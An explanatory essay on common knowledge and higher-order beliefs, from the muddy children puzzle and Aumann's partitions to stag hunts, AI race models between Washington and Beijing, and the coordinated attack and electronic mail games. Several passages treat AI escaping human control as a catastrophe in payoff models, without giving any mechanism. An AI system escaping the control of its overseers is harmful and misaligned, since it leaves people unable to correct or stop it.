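# Common knowledge and higher-order beliefs in coordination and deterrence

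## What is common knowledge, and how does it differ from everyone knowing?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge* (Geanakoplos, 1992) treats it as the limit of this chain of reasoning. The idea is used mainly in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, but also in philosophy and computer science. Scholars of war and diplomacy use it to explain why states issue joint declarations, hide some weapons and display others. It also bears on whether the United States and China could both hold back on the most dangerous work in AI, since each government's choice may depend on what it thinks the other believes.

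Mutual knowledge is much weaker than common knowledge. It requires only that each person know the fact, not that anyone know that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class waiting for its instructor, Peter. Every student arrives knowing that he will be late, and each may think that she alone knows. Then one student says aloud that Peter told her he would be late again. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know he will be late, and that they know she knows it too.

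A belief about another person's beliefs is a higher-order belief. "Ann thinks that Bob thinks it will rain" is second-order, "Ann thinks that Bob thinks that Ann thinks it will rain" is third-order, and further layers can be added in the same way. People do act on beliefs with a few of these layers. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's evening gown and says that it was his fault. He already knew that, and he could tell from her glare that she knew it too. He said it because he wanted her to know that he knew. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, analyse a similar need in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hidden information. In one position, a player can make her move safely only if she knows that her partner knows her strategy, because only then can she count on the partner to draw the right conclusion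 from the move.

### The muddy children

The standard demonstration that these levels matter is a puzzle about children with dirty faces. Its origin is uncertain. The oldest possible source that van Ditmarsch (2026) found in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* is an 1823 footnote to Rabelais. It describes a party game in which two players secretly blacken their neighbours' faces with burnt cork, and each victim laughs, thinking the joke is on somebody else. In 1942 Maurice Kraitchik published a version with three philosophers, and in 1953 the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published one with three ladies in a railway carriage.

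In the modern version, some children have been playing outside. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. They are honest and reason perfectly, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then asks any child who knows she is muddy to step forward, and repeats the request until someone does.

The children are Alice, Bob and Cath. If only Alice is muddy, she sees two clean faces, concludes that her own is muddy, and steps forward at the first request. If Alice and Bob are both muddy, Alice sees mud on Bob and none on Cath. If her own face were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have stepped forward at the first request. He did not, so she steps forward at the second request, and so does Bob, who has reasoned the same way about her. If all three are muddy, Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob and Cath would be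 the only muddy ones and would both step forward at the second request. They do not, so she steps forward at the third request, as do Bob and Cath, who have reasoned the same way.

With three muddy faces in the room, every child could see at least two of them, so they all knew that at least one child was muddy before the father said so. Yet Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that without his remark no child would ever work out that she was muddy, however often the father asked.

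Counting the possibilities shows why. Three children, each either muddy or clean, make eight possible situations. Without the father's remark, no child could deduce the state of her own face in any of them, so everyone expects silence after every request and learns nothing from it. The remark rules out the situation in which all three are clean. A lone muddy child would then know she is muddy, so silence after the first request rules out the three situations with one muddy child. Silence after the second request rules out the three with two, leaving only the situation in which all three are muddy.

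But every child had already ruled out the situation in which nobody is muddy, so it remained possible only in one child's reasoning about what another thinks a third knows. Alice sees mud on Bob and Cath, but for all she knows her own face is clean. If it were clean, Bob would see mud only on Cath and could not tell whether his own face was clean. If both Alice's and Bob's faces were clean, Cath would see no mud. So Alice cannot rule out that Bob cannot rule out that Cath sees no mud. Everyone knows that somebody is muddy, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but not everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it.

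Halpern and Moses show that, in general, a group with *k* muddy children starts with *k* − 1 levels of "everyone knows" and needs *k* to solve the puzzle. Three muddy children, for example, need only a third level, so the puzzle does not strictly require common knowledge. The father's remark supplies every level at once because it is a public event, which all the children observe while seeing that the others observe it too.

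The father's remark helps the children only because it is public. Halpern and Moses note that it would have been no help if he had taken each child aside and told her privately, without the others noticing. In a subtler variant described by van Ditmarsch, the father tells the children that he will give each of them a private envelope with truthful information about the mud, but not when. Suppose that two children, Alice and Bob, are muddy and that every envelope has arrived before the first request. Nobody ever steps forward, because when Bob stands still, Alice cannot tell whether he saw mud on her or had not received his envelope yet.

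The children's success also depends on their confidence in each other's reasoning, and one child's mistake can mislead the others. If only Alice is muddy and she fails to step forward at the first request, Bob and Cath will each wrongly infer that they are muddy and step forward at the second.

### States, partitions and the "knows" operator

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, formalized common knowledge to prove a theorem about people who share their probability estimates. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) restate the construction compactly in *Common Knowledge with Probability 1*. It starts from a list of states, each a full description of how things might stand. Each person's information divides the list into cells, and this division is her information partition. She can tell which cell contains the true state, but she cannot tell the states within that cell apart. An event is the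 set of states in which some statement is true. A person knows an event in a given state if the cell containing that state lies entirely inside the event, so that the statement is true in every state she cannot rule out.

An example with two muddy children is enough to show how common knowledge works. The partitions below are adapted from a slightly larger example in Rasmusen's *Notes on Common Knowledge* (2009), with the mud added.

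| State | Alice's face | Bob's face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | muddy | muddy |
| 2 | clean | muddy |
| 3 | muddy | clean |
| 4 | clean | clean |

Alice sees only Bob's face, so her cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Bob sees only Alice's face, so his cells are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Let E = {1, 2, 3} be the event that at least one of them is muddy.

A(E) is the set of states in which Alice knows E, and B(E) is the set in which Bob does. Alice's cell {1, 2} lies inside E and her cell {3, 4} does not, so A(E) = {1, 2}. In the same way, B(E) = {1, 3}. Only state 1 is in both sets, so E is mutual knowledge only in state 1.

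B(E) is itself a set of states, so we can apply Alice's operator to it to find the states in which she knows that Bob knows. Neither of her cells fits inside B(E) = {1, 3}, so A(B(E)) is empty. In state 1, both children know that someone is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it.

Aumann's result makes it unnecessary to check infinitely many levels one at a time. One merges any cells from the two partitions that share a state, and keeps merging until no blocks overlap. The result is the finest common coarsening of the two partitions, the most detailed division that splits no one's cells. An event is common knowledge in a state exactly when it is true throughout the block that contains that state. Here {1, 2} overlaps {1, 3}, which overlaps {3, 4}, so all the states merge into one block, {1, 2, 3, 4}. Since E is false in state 4, it is not common knowledge in any state. One can also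 trace the failure as a path from state 1, where Alice cannot rule out state 2, to state 2, where Bob could not rule out state 4.

Now suppose the father speaks, on the understanding that he would have kept quiet if he had seen two clean faces. Both children can then tell state 4 from the rest. Alice's cells become {1, 2}, {3} and {4}, and Bob's become {1, 3}, {2} and {4}. The merged blocks are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. E is true throughout {1, 2, 3}, so it is now common knowledge in state 1.

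In state 1, however, Alice's cell is {1, 2} and Bob's is {1, 3} both before and after he speaks, so neither has learned anything about the mud. His announcement changed the cells they would have had in states 2 and 3, which did not occur. An announcement can therefore change what people are able to infer by changing what each of them would have known had things been different.

The model makes some strong assumptions. Alice must know how Bob's information is partitioned, Bob must know that she knows, and so on, so the model assumes some common knowledge from the start. Brandenburger and Dekel point out that the partitions are common knowledge only "in an informal sense", because they are not themselves events on the list of states. Aumann, who returned to the question in *Interactive epistemology I*, enlarges the list to cover what people might know about each other's information. The enlarged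 list is uncountably infinite even when the original uncertainty was over a few facts. A partition also implies that anyone who does not know something knows that she does not know it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result that standard models of this kind cannot properly represent a person to whom some possibility has never occurred. These simplifications are harmless for two children in a room, but not for two governments guessing at what each other's intelligence services can see.

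### Lewis's shared basis

David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). Nobody thinks through infinitely many levels of belief, and his account doesn't require it. It concerns what people have reason to believe, whether or not they actually believe it.

Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, sets out Lewis's definition of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when some state of affairs, called the basis, meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe that the basis holds, the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that it holds, and the basis indicates the fact to everyone. By "indicates" Lewis meant that a reason to believe that the basis holds would thereby be a reason to believe the other thing.

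Vromen quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer in which two people dine across a table with a candle between them. Their common knowledge of the candle rests on how they are seated, with the candle in plain view. If you and I are the diners, I have reason to believe that the candle is there. I can also see that you are facing it, so if you draw conclusions as I do, you have reason to believe that it is there. You can make the same inference about me, and since I have reason to believe that you reason as I do, I have reason to believe that you have reason to believe that I have reason to believe that the candle is there. Each repetition of this step adds a higher level. These levels are available to us even if we take the step only once or twice, or never.

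That step is also the weak point of the argument. I can infer what the basis indicates to you from what it indicates to me only if I have reason to think that you share my background information and standards of inference. Vromen observes that Lewis relied on this step without proving it from his definitions. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), reconstructed the theory more formally and derived the step from two added assumptions. Vromen objects that on their reading nobody could have reasons for two contradictory conclusions, which people plainly sometimes do, and he offers a different repair. On any of these versions, the parties must still interpret the evidence the same way, so two rivals who look at the same test result in the same room can lack common knowledge of what it means.

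Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because his definition does not guarantee that what people have common reason to believe is true.

His account and the endless series of levels can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, discuss an example by the philosopher Harvey Lederman. Two contestants on a game show, in full view of each other, look at a toy sailboat whose mast is 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. A contestant who presses alone pays $100, and if the mast is too short, anyone who presses pays. Because eyesight is inexact, a mast that looks 300 cm tall to one man might, for all he knows, look slightly shorter to the other, who might think that it looks shorter still to the first. With a margin of 10 cm, twenty such steps bring the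 chain down to 100 cm. So by the strict definition it is not common knowledge that the mast is tall enough, even though its height seems obviously public between them.

Bozdag and Roy answer that Lewis's kind of common knowledge survives, because a person can have good reason to believe something without having ruled out its opposite. This is a persuasive account of what people ordinarily mean by "public", but it does not settle how strong the reasons must be before a sensible contestant presses the button.

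Thomas Schelling, an economist and theorist of nuclear strategy, saw the importance of such reasoning before Lewis did. In 1960 he described a couple who lose each other in a department store, where each has to go where the other will expect to be expected. Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report, published in 1969, the year of Lewis's book. Aumann reached his definition independently in 1976. Brandenburger and Dekel credit Aumann with the first formal definition, but the dates in the Stanford Encyclopedia suggest that Friedell was first. Game theorists learned the concept mostly from writers who came after Lewis, and Cubitt and Sugden argue that they therefore overlooked some of the best parts of his theory.

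### Two games

Unlike Schelling's couple, rivals don't want exactly the same thing, and whether their beliefs about each other matter depends on how their interests conflict. Game theorists usually start with two small games in which Alice and Bob choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each box is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

This is a prisoner's dilemma:

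| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 3 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, so she has no need to guess what he will do, still less what he thinks she will do. The same goes for Bob, and they end with 3 each when they could have had 4. It might be common knowledge between them that both would prefer 4, and in a single play that would change nothing. (If they expect to meet again, today's choice can affect tomorrow's, and beliefs come back in.)

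Cooperation can also fail when people act one after the other. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help with the harvest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them Fiona and Alan. If Fiona helps first, Alan will have nothing more to gain from her once his crop is in, so he won't help with hers. Fiona knows what Alan stands to gain and that he will act on it, so she refuses to help, and both lose corn. Her accurate beliefs about Alan keep them from cooperating.

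The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating means hunting the stag. The payoffs differ from those of the prisoner's dilemma only in the reward for defecting against a cooperator, which is 3 instead of 5.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

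Alice now prefers to cooperate if Bob will, and to defect if he won't. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability *p*, staying with the stag is worth 4*p* to her on average. The hare is worth 3, so she should cooperate only if *p* is above three-quarters.

Bob makes the same calculation, so to predict what he will do, Alice has to estimate how likely he thinks she is to cooperate. Suppose she is certain that Bob would rather have the stag, but believes he puts the chance of her cooperating at only 60 per cent. At those odds the stag is worth 2.4 to him, so she expects him to hunt a hare and does the same. If Bob was in fact 90 per cent sure of her, he waits by the stag alone and gets nothing. Both wanted to cooperate, and each was right about what the other wanted, but the hunt failed because Alice was wrong about how likely Bob thought she was to cooperate.

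If two hunters had common knowledge that both would cooperate to hunt a stag, neither would have to guess what the other would do. Common knowledge of the payoffs alone does not remove that uncertainty. If each expects the other to chase a hare, both are right to chase hares, even when both know, and know that the other knows, that hunting the stag together would be better for both.

How much confidence they need depends on the stakes. Lederman's contestants are also playing a stag hunt once they are satisfied about the mast, but a contestant who presses alone loses only $100, while one who presses along with the other gains $1,000. Each should therefore press if he thinks the other is more than 1/11 likely to press, whereas each hunter needs to think the other is more than 3/4 likely to cooperate.

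## When does restraint between AI rivals depend on what each thinks the other believes?

Whether Washington and Beijing need to know each other's fears about AI depends on which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each will race regardless of what it thinks the other believes, but in a stag hunt those beliefs can decide the outcome.

The two games differ in the reward for racing while the other side holds back. For a government, this reward is the benefit of reaching the most powerful AI first, minus the harm that its own haste might do. Much of the argument about the AI race is over the size of that benefit and that harm.

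A model of AI rivalry can produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out the harm that AI itself could cause. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down to make its AI safer then loses security whenever the other keeps going, so both cut safety to the minimum. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while the danger from AI itself lies in the future. Some officials may well think this way, but the formula doesn't include catastrophe, so the result would be the same however likely or severe a catastrophe was.

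### Putting the danger into the payoffs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one will develop AGI, and it gets a payoff of *A*, while the other gets a smaller payoff of *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the dangers of misuse, war and loss of control (AI systems acting outside effective human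 control, with no ready way for people to regain it).

Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, whichever pace the other has chosen, so the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is greater than the cost *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt with two equilibria, outcomes that neither country can improve on by changing course alone. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both accelerate. Both countries prefer the first. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 2.4, so a cost of 1 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 4 makes it a stag hunt.

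If its rival is accelerating, a country adds nothing to *c* by accelerating too, because the rival has already put both countries in danger. The danger therefore gives a country a reason to hold back only to the extent that it thinks its rival will hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, collecting returns from ordinary progress in the meantime. If AGI is likely to be many rounds away, these returns can outweigh the prize, and each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. Restraint can then last even where a single play would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that steady development yields more before AGI than accelerating together, and that each can detect the other's acceleration.

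Repetition does not help in every model. In a later RAND paper, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single play both choose sabotage. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. (Whether the threat of sabotage could itself deter a race is another matter.)

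In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their survival. A rival that understood this would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat any army would also be the worst kind to lose control of, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own country's government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. Their argument holds without an estimate of how likely loss of control is, but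 only if both governments see these dangers.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how the level of danger changes the game. Suppose that Washington and Beijing can each pause or race. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. A side that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The winner's AI escapes control with probability *p*, in which case both sides suffer a harm of *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *W*.

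Let *W* be 1, *D* be 9 and *p* be 15 per cent. The expected harm from a race is then 0.15 × 9 = 1.35. A government that races alone has an 85 per cent chance of gaining 1, so its payoff is 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50. The other government gets −0.85 − 1.35 = −2.20. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out and each is left with −1.35. Washington's payoff comes first in each box:

| | Beijing pauses | Beijing races |
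|---|---|---|
| **Washington pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.20, −0.50 |
| **Washington races** | −0.50, −2.20 | −1.35, −1.35 |

This is a stag hunt, because pausing is better if the rival pauses (0 against −0.50) and racing is better if the rival races (−1.35 against −2.20). If *p* were 5 per cent, racing alone would be worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. That is better than the 0 from pausing together, so the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

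In general, racing alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. This falls below 0, and the game becomes a stag hunt, once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 50 per cent for a government that thinks catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

Even in a stag hunt, racing improves a government's position by (1 − *p*)*W* whatever the other side does, and adds *pD* to the expected harm only if the other side would have paused. A government should therefore pause only if it puts the probability that the other side will pause above (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). This second formula is worked out here from the same assumptions. The required confidence falls as the AI becomes more dangerous. With *D* at nine times *W*, it is about 63 per cent when *p* is 15 per cent, and about 26 per cent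 when *p* is 30 per cent.

With the same numbers, a mistake about the other side's beliefs can start a race that neither side wants. Suppose both governments put the danger at 15 per cent, but Washington thinks Beijing puts it at 5 per cent. Beijing would race at 5 per cent whatever it expected Washington to do, so Washington expects Beijing to race and decides to race too.

Now suppose Washington knows that Beijing's estimate is 15 per cent, but thinks Beijing believes Washington's is 5 per cent. Washington then expects Beijing to predict that Washington will race, and to race in response. So Washington races too, even though it knows that both governments fear the AI enough to pause. Its mistake is about what Beijing thinks Washington believes. Similar mistakes are possible at every higher level of belief. Common knowledge that both estimates are 15 per cent would rule them all out.

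As with the hunters, common knowledge of the danger would not guarantee cooperation, because each government might still expect the other to race out of habit or hostility. It is not necessary either, because a government that was 63 per cent sure of a pause for some other reason, such as good inspections, would also pause. Common knowledge removes one important reason to expect a race, and it can decide the outcome when the two sides' confidence is near the threshold. If both governments put the danger at only 5 per cent, they would still race even if that estimate were common knowledge.

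Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until the two countries have ways to coordinate "grounded in a common knowledge of the global risks of advancing toward AGI". The worked example gives this view some support, but their basic model cannot test it. The model assumes that both countries have the same information and perceive the benefits and risks in the same way, so neither can be mistaken about how much the other fears. They suggest that future work might add differing perceptions and incomplete information. Their model shows that the size of the perceived danger matters. It is reasonable to infer that each side must also know how the other perceives the danger, especially as each government will have its own uncertain evidence of it.

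### Four worlds

In the worked example, a government that pauses alone is sure to lose, so it always does better to race if its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the state that pauses some chance of winning. In its model, a state can race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which makes its AI safe but slows it down. The paper bases the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, though none of these measured the risk of a race directly. One state may be ahead of the other, and neither knows for certain whether superintelligence is possible.

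There are four possible results, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- **Preemption:** the only stable outcome is a race.
- **Trust:** both states prefer a mutual pause, but each fears pausing alone. This is the stag hunt.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states find it best to pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Which world the states are in depends mainly on how bad they think catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give Preemption when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and Safe Harmony when it is worse than that. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less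 certain to bring victory.

Above the upper boundary, restraint does not require common knowledge. When there is little technological uncertainty, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first with a safe system. If it fears catastrophe enough, it will not give up that chance by racing, so it pauses whatever its rival does or believes. Beliefs about the rival decide the outcome only in the Trust world, between the two boundaries.

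In this model, one side still wins even when both pause, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. This makes restraint look more attractive than it might to a government that had to give up any chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see loss of control as worse than they used to, and point to opinion polls, statements by scientists and new government institutes for AI safety. If they are right, the Trust world may be getting nearer. But this evidence is mostly about how worried people are, not how worried each government thinks the other is. Roussel and colleagues leave the effect of beliefs about the other side's beliefs to future work.

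### When the prize outweighs the fear

Two governments may race even if each perfectly understands the other's fears. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous danger need not restrain them. The first to deploy AGI pays the cost of building it and takes the prize if the AI is safe. If it is unsafe, both sides suffer the same catastrophe. The expected harm is the same whether a government leads or follows, so it does not affect its choice between them.

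Suppose that the AI costs 1 to build and has an 85 per cent chance of being safe, and that the winner takes everything. By Tan's formulas, each side will hurry to deploy once the prize is worth more than about 1.2. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 9, deployment is worth the risk in its own right only when the prize exceeds about 2.8. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where governments deploy although they expect to lose by it. If the loss would be 90, the region stretches from 1.2 to about 17. The worse catastrophe widens the region but does not raise the prize at which governments start to deploy.

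The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a simpler version of the argument, in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other getting it first more than it fears the danger.

Tan's result assumes that a government must choose between deploying first and letting its rival deploy first, which leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. This is the right comparison for a government with no confidence that its rival will hold back. In the worked example, too, the danger doesn't affect the decision when that confidence is zero. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. Which model fits therefore depends partly on what each government believes about the other.

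Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. China also doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. But they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. In a stag hunt this could happen even if the talk was false, because a government that believes its rival is racing does best to race too.

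Still, a government might want the prize so much that no reassurance would stop it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. In the worked example, a government that thought catastrophe only twice as bad as defeat would be in a prisoner's dilemma unless it put the danger above 33 per cent.

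In a similar example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too.

Fear of catastrophe can speed up a race if each side trusts its own engineers more than the other's. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and calculates it by multiplying the harm of catastrophe by the difference between the two sides' chances of building a safe AI, as one side sees them. If a government gives itself an 85 per cent chance and its rival 75 per cent, and the harm of catastrophe is 9, the premium is 0.9. Even if two governments had common knowledge that both consider AI dangerous, each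 could still conclude that it should build the AI itself. Common knowledge could restrain them only if it included the danger from their own systems.

Changing the payoffs could help where better information would not. Tan proposes, among other things, that the winner share the prize. With the numbers above, promising the loser about 36 per cent of it would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two countries combined, and an equal split would remove the advantage of being first. But the promise works only if each country believes that the other would keep it after winning and becoming the most powerful state in the world.

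### A laggard who races anyway

In the Subversion world the difficulty is different, because the laggard may race even when each side knows exactly what the other believes. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides paused. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent. If there is little technological uncertainty and the winner takes everything, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that the laggard will race if it thinks catastrophe is less than about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. A leader who shares that view will still pause if it thinks catastrophe is at least about 1.4 times as bad. To stop the laggard from racing, the leader would have to make racing less rewarding for it or losing less frightening.

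### Can either side check?

A government's confidence in its rival also depends on what it can observe. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation needs common knowledge and robust ways to verify what each country is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. They say verification has succeeded under these conditions before.

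*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had features that made restraint easier, such as being easier to observe or to separate from civilian uses. With AI, the same hardware and training methods serve civilian and military purposes, so an agreement restricting only military AI would be extremely hard to enforce. Today's leading systems are general-purpose models that companies sell to the public, which supports this view, although a very large superintelligence project might still stand out.

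Imperfect inspections can still be useful. In the worked example, when the danger is 30 per cent, a government can sensibly pause even if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to cheat. When the danger is 5 per cent and the game is played only once, even perfect inspections would not make a pause worthwhile, because each side would want to race if it knew its rival was pausing. To sustain a pause, inspections would then have to trigger some penalty.

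Good information can also undermine restraint. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm both sides while AGI is far off, since each can see that the other is not about to deploy. Once one side gets close, the other can see from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it may launch an unsafe system first. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Restraint would then depend on many more parties than two governments, and inspectors could no longer rely on watching a few large data centres.

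## Why can messages that almost always arrive fail to create common knowledge?

Suppose Washington privately tells Beijing that it is afraid of losing control of AI and will pause if Beijing does. Before acting, Washington wants to know that the message reached the people who decide, so Beijing confirms. Now Beijing wants to know that its confirmation arrived. Computer scientists found the same problem in machines that have to act together over a faulty network, and proved that no number of confirmations solves it.

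### Two generals and a messenger

In the coordinated attack problem, two generals occupy hills on either side of an enemy camp. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. Neither will attack unless he is certain the other will too. They can communicate only by sending a messenger past the enemy, who may catch him. Halpern and Moses credit the problem to the computer scientist Jim Gray, who described it in 1978, and ask how long the generals need to coordinate an attack on a night when every message happens to get through.

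The generals can never attack. General A sends a messenger with word to attack at dawn. The messenger arrives, but A doesn't know he did, so B sends him back with a confirmation. The confirmation arrives too, but B doesn't know it did, and he knows that A would not attack without it. So A must confirm the confirmation, and so on.

The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose that some plan guarantees a joint attack once five messages have arrived. Whoever sent the fifth cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Since the plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must attack even if the fifth message never reaches him. Four messages are therefore enough. The same reasoning reduces four to three, and eventually one to none. But if no message arrives, B has never heard of the attack and stays where he is. So no such plan exists, however many messages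 it uses.

Each delivery adds one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows A's plan, and after the second, A knows that B knows it. Halpern and Moses prove that under any plan that guarantees a joint attack, the generals must have common knowledge that they are attacking, which takes every level. They also prove that where any message might fail to arrive, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. (Two people who share a clock can have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five, but no message gave it to them.)

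Even when delivery is reliable, a fact has to become common knowledge for everyone at the same instant, because nobody can have common knowledge of something while another member of the group lacks it. Practical computer networks cannot guarantee perfect simultaneity, so Halpern and Moses conclude that these networks cannot, strictly speaking, attain common knowledge. They propose weaker aims that networks can achieve, such as guaranteeing that everyone acts within a fixed time of everyone else. It can also be safe to assume that a fact is common knowledge if nobody will ever observe anything that contradicts the assumption.

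### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, but Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that the problem can persist even if they would accept a small risk. Lederman (2017) gives a version with convenient numbers in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*.

A coin toss decides whether conditions are good or bad. Alice and Bob each choose between a safe action, which always pays 0, and a bold one. In bad conditions the bold action costs 2 whatever the other player does. In good conditions they are in a stag hunt:

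| | Bob is bold | Bob is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is bold** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Alice is safe** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Even in good conditions, a player should be bold only if she thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be bold too.

Only Alice sees the result of the toss. If conditions are good, her computer sends a message to Bob's, and each computer automatically replies to every message it receives. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player's screen then shows how many messages that player's computer has sent.

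Suppose Bob's screen shows 0. Either conditions are bad, which had a 50 per cent chance, or they are good and Alice's first message was lost, which together had a 5 per cent chance. Bob is therefore about 91 per cent sure that conditions are bad, and he plays safe.

If Alice's screen shows 1, she knows that conditions are good, but she has received no answer. Either her message was lost (a 10 per cent chance), or it arrived and Bob's answer was lost (90 per cent of 10 per cent, or 9 per cent). The odds are therefore 10 to 9 that Bob has heard nothing and will play safe. Even if he would be bold after hearing from her, her expected payoff from being bold is 9/19 × 1 − 10/19 × 2 = −11/19, or about −0.58, so she plays safe too.

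If Bob's screen shows 1, he also knows that conditions are good. But the odds are again 10 to 9 that his answer was lost, which would leave Alice's screen at 1. He can work out that she would then play safe, so he does too. The same reasoning leads Alice to play safe at 2, then Bob at 2, and so on without limit. If both screens show 17, each player knows that conditions are good, knows that the other knows it, and so on through many levels, yet both play safe as if nobody had sent anything.

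A more reliable network does not help. When a player's last message goes unanswered, either the message or the reply was lost, and it is always slightly more likely that the message was. If only 1 per cent of messages are lost, the average exchange runs to a hundred messages, but the chance that an unanswered message was itself lost is still just over 50 per cent.

The size of the loss from being bold alone does matter. If it were 0.5 instead of 2, Alice would need to be only one-third sure of Bob, so a 9-in-19 chance would be enough for her at the first step. Rubinstein's result requires a game in which players do better by not being bold when the other player is roughly as likely to be bold as not.

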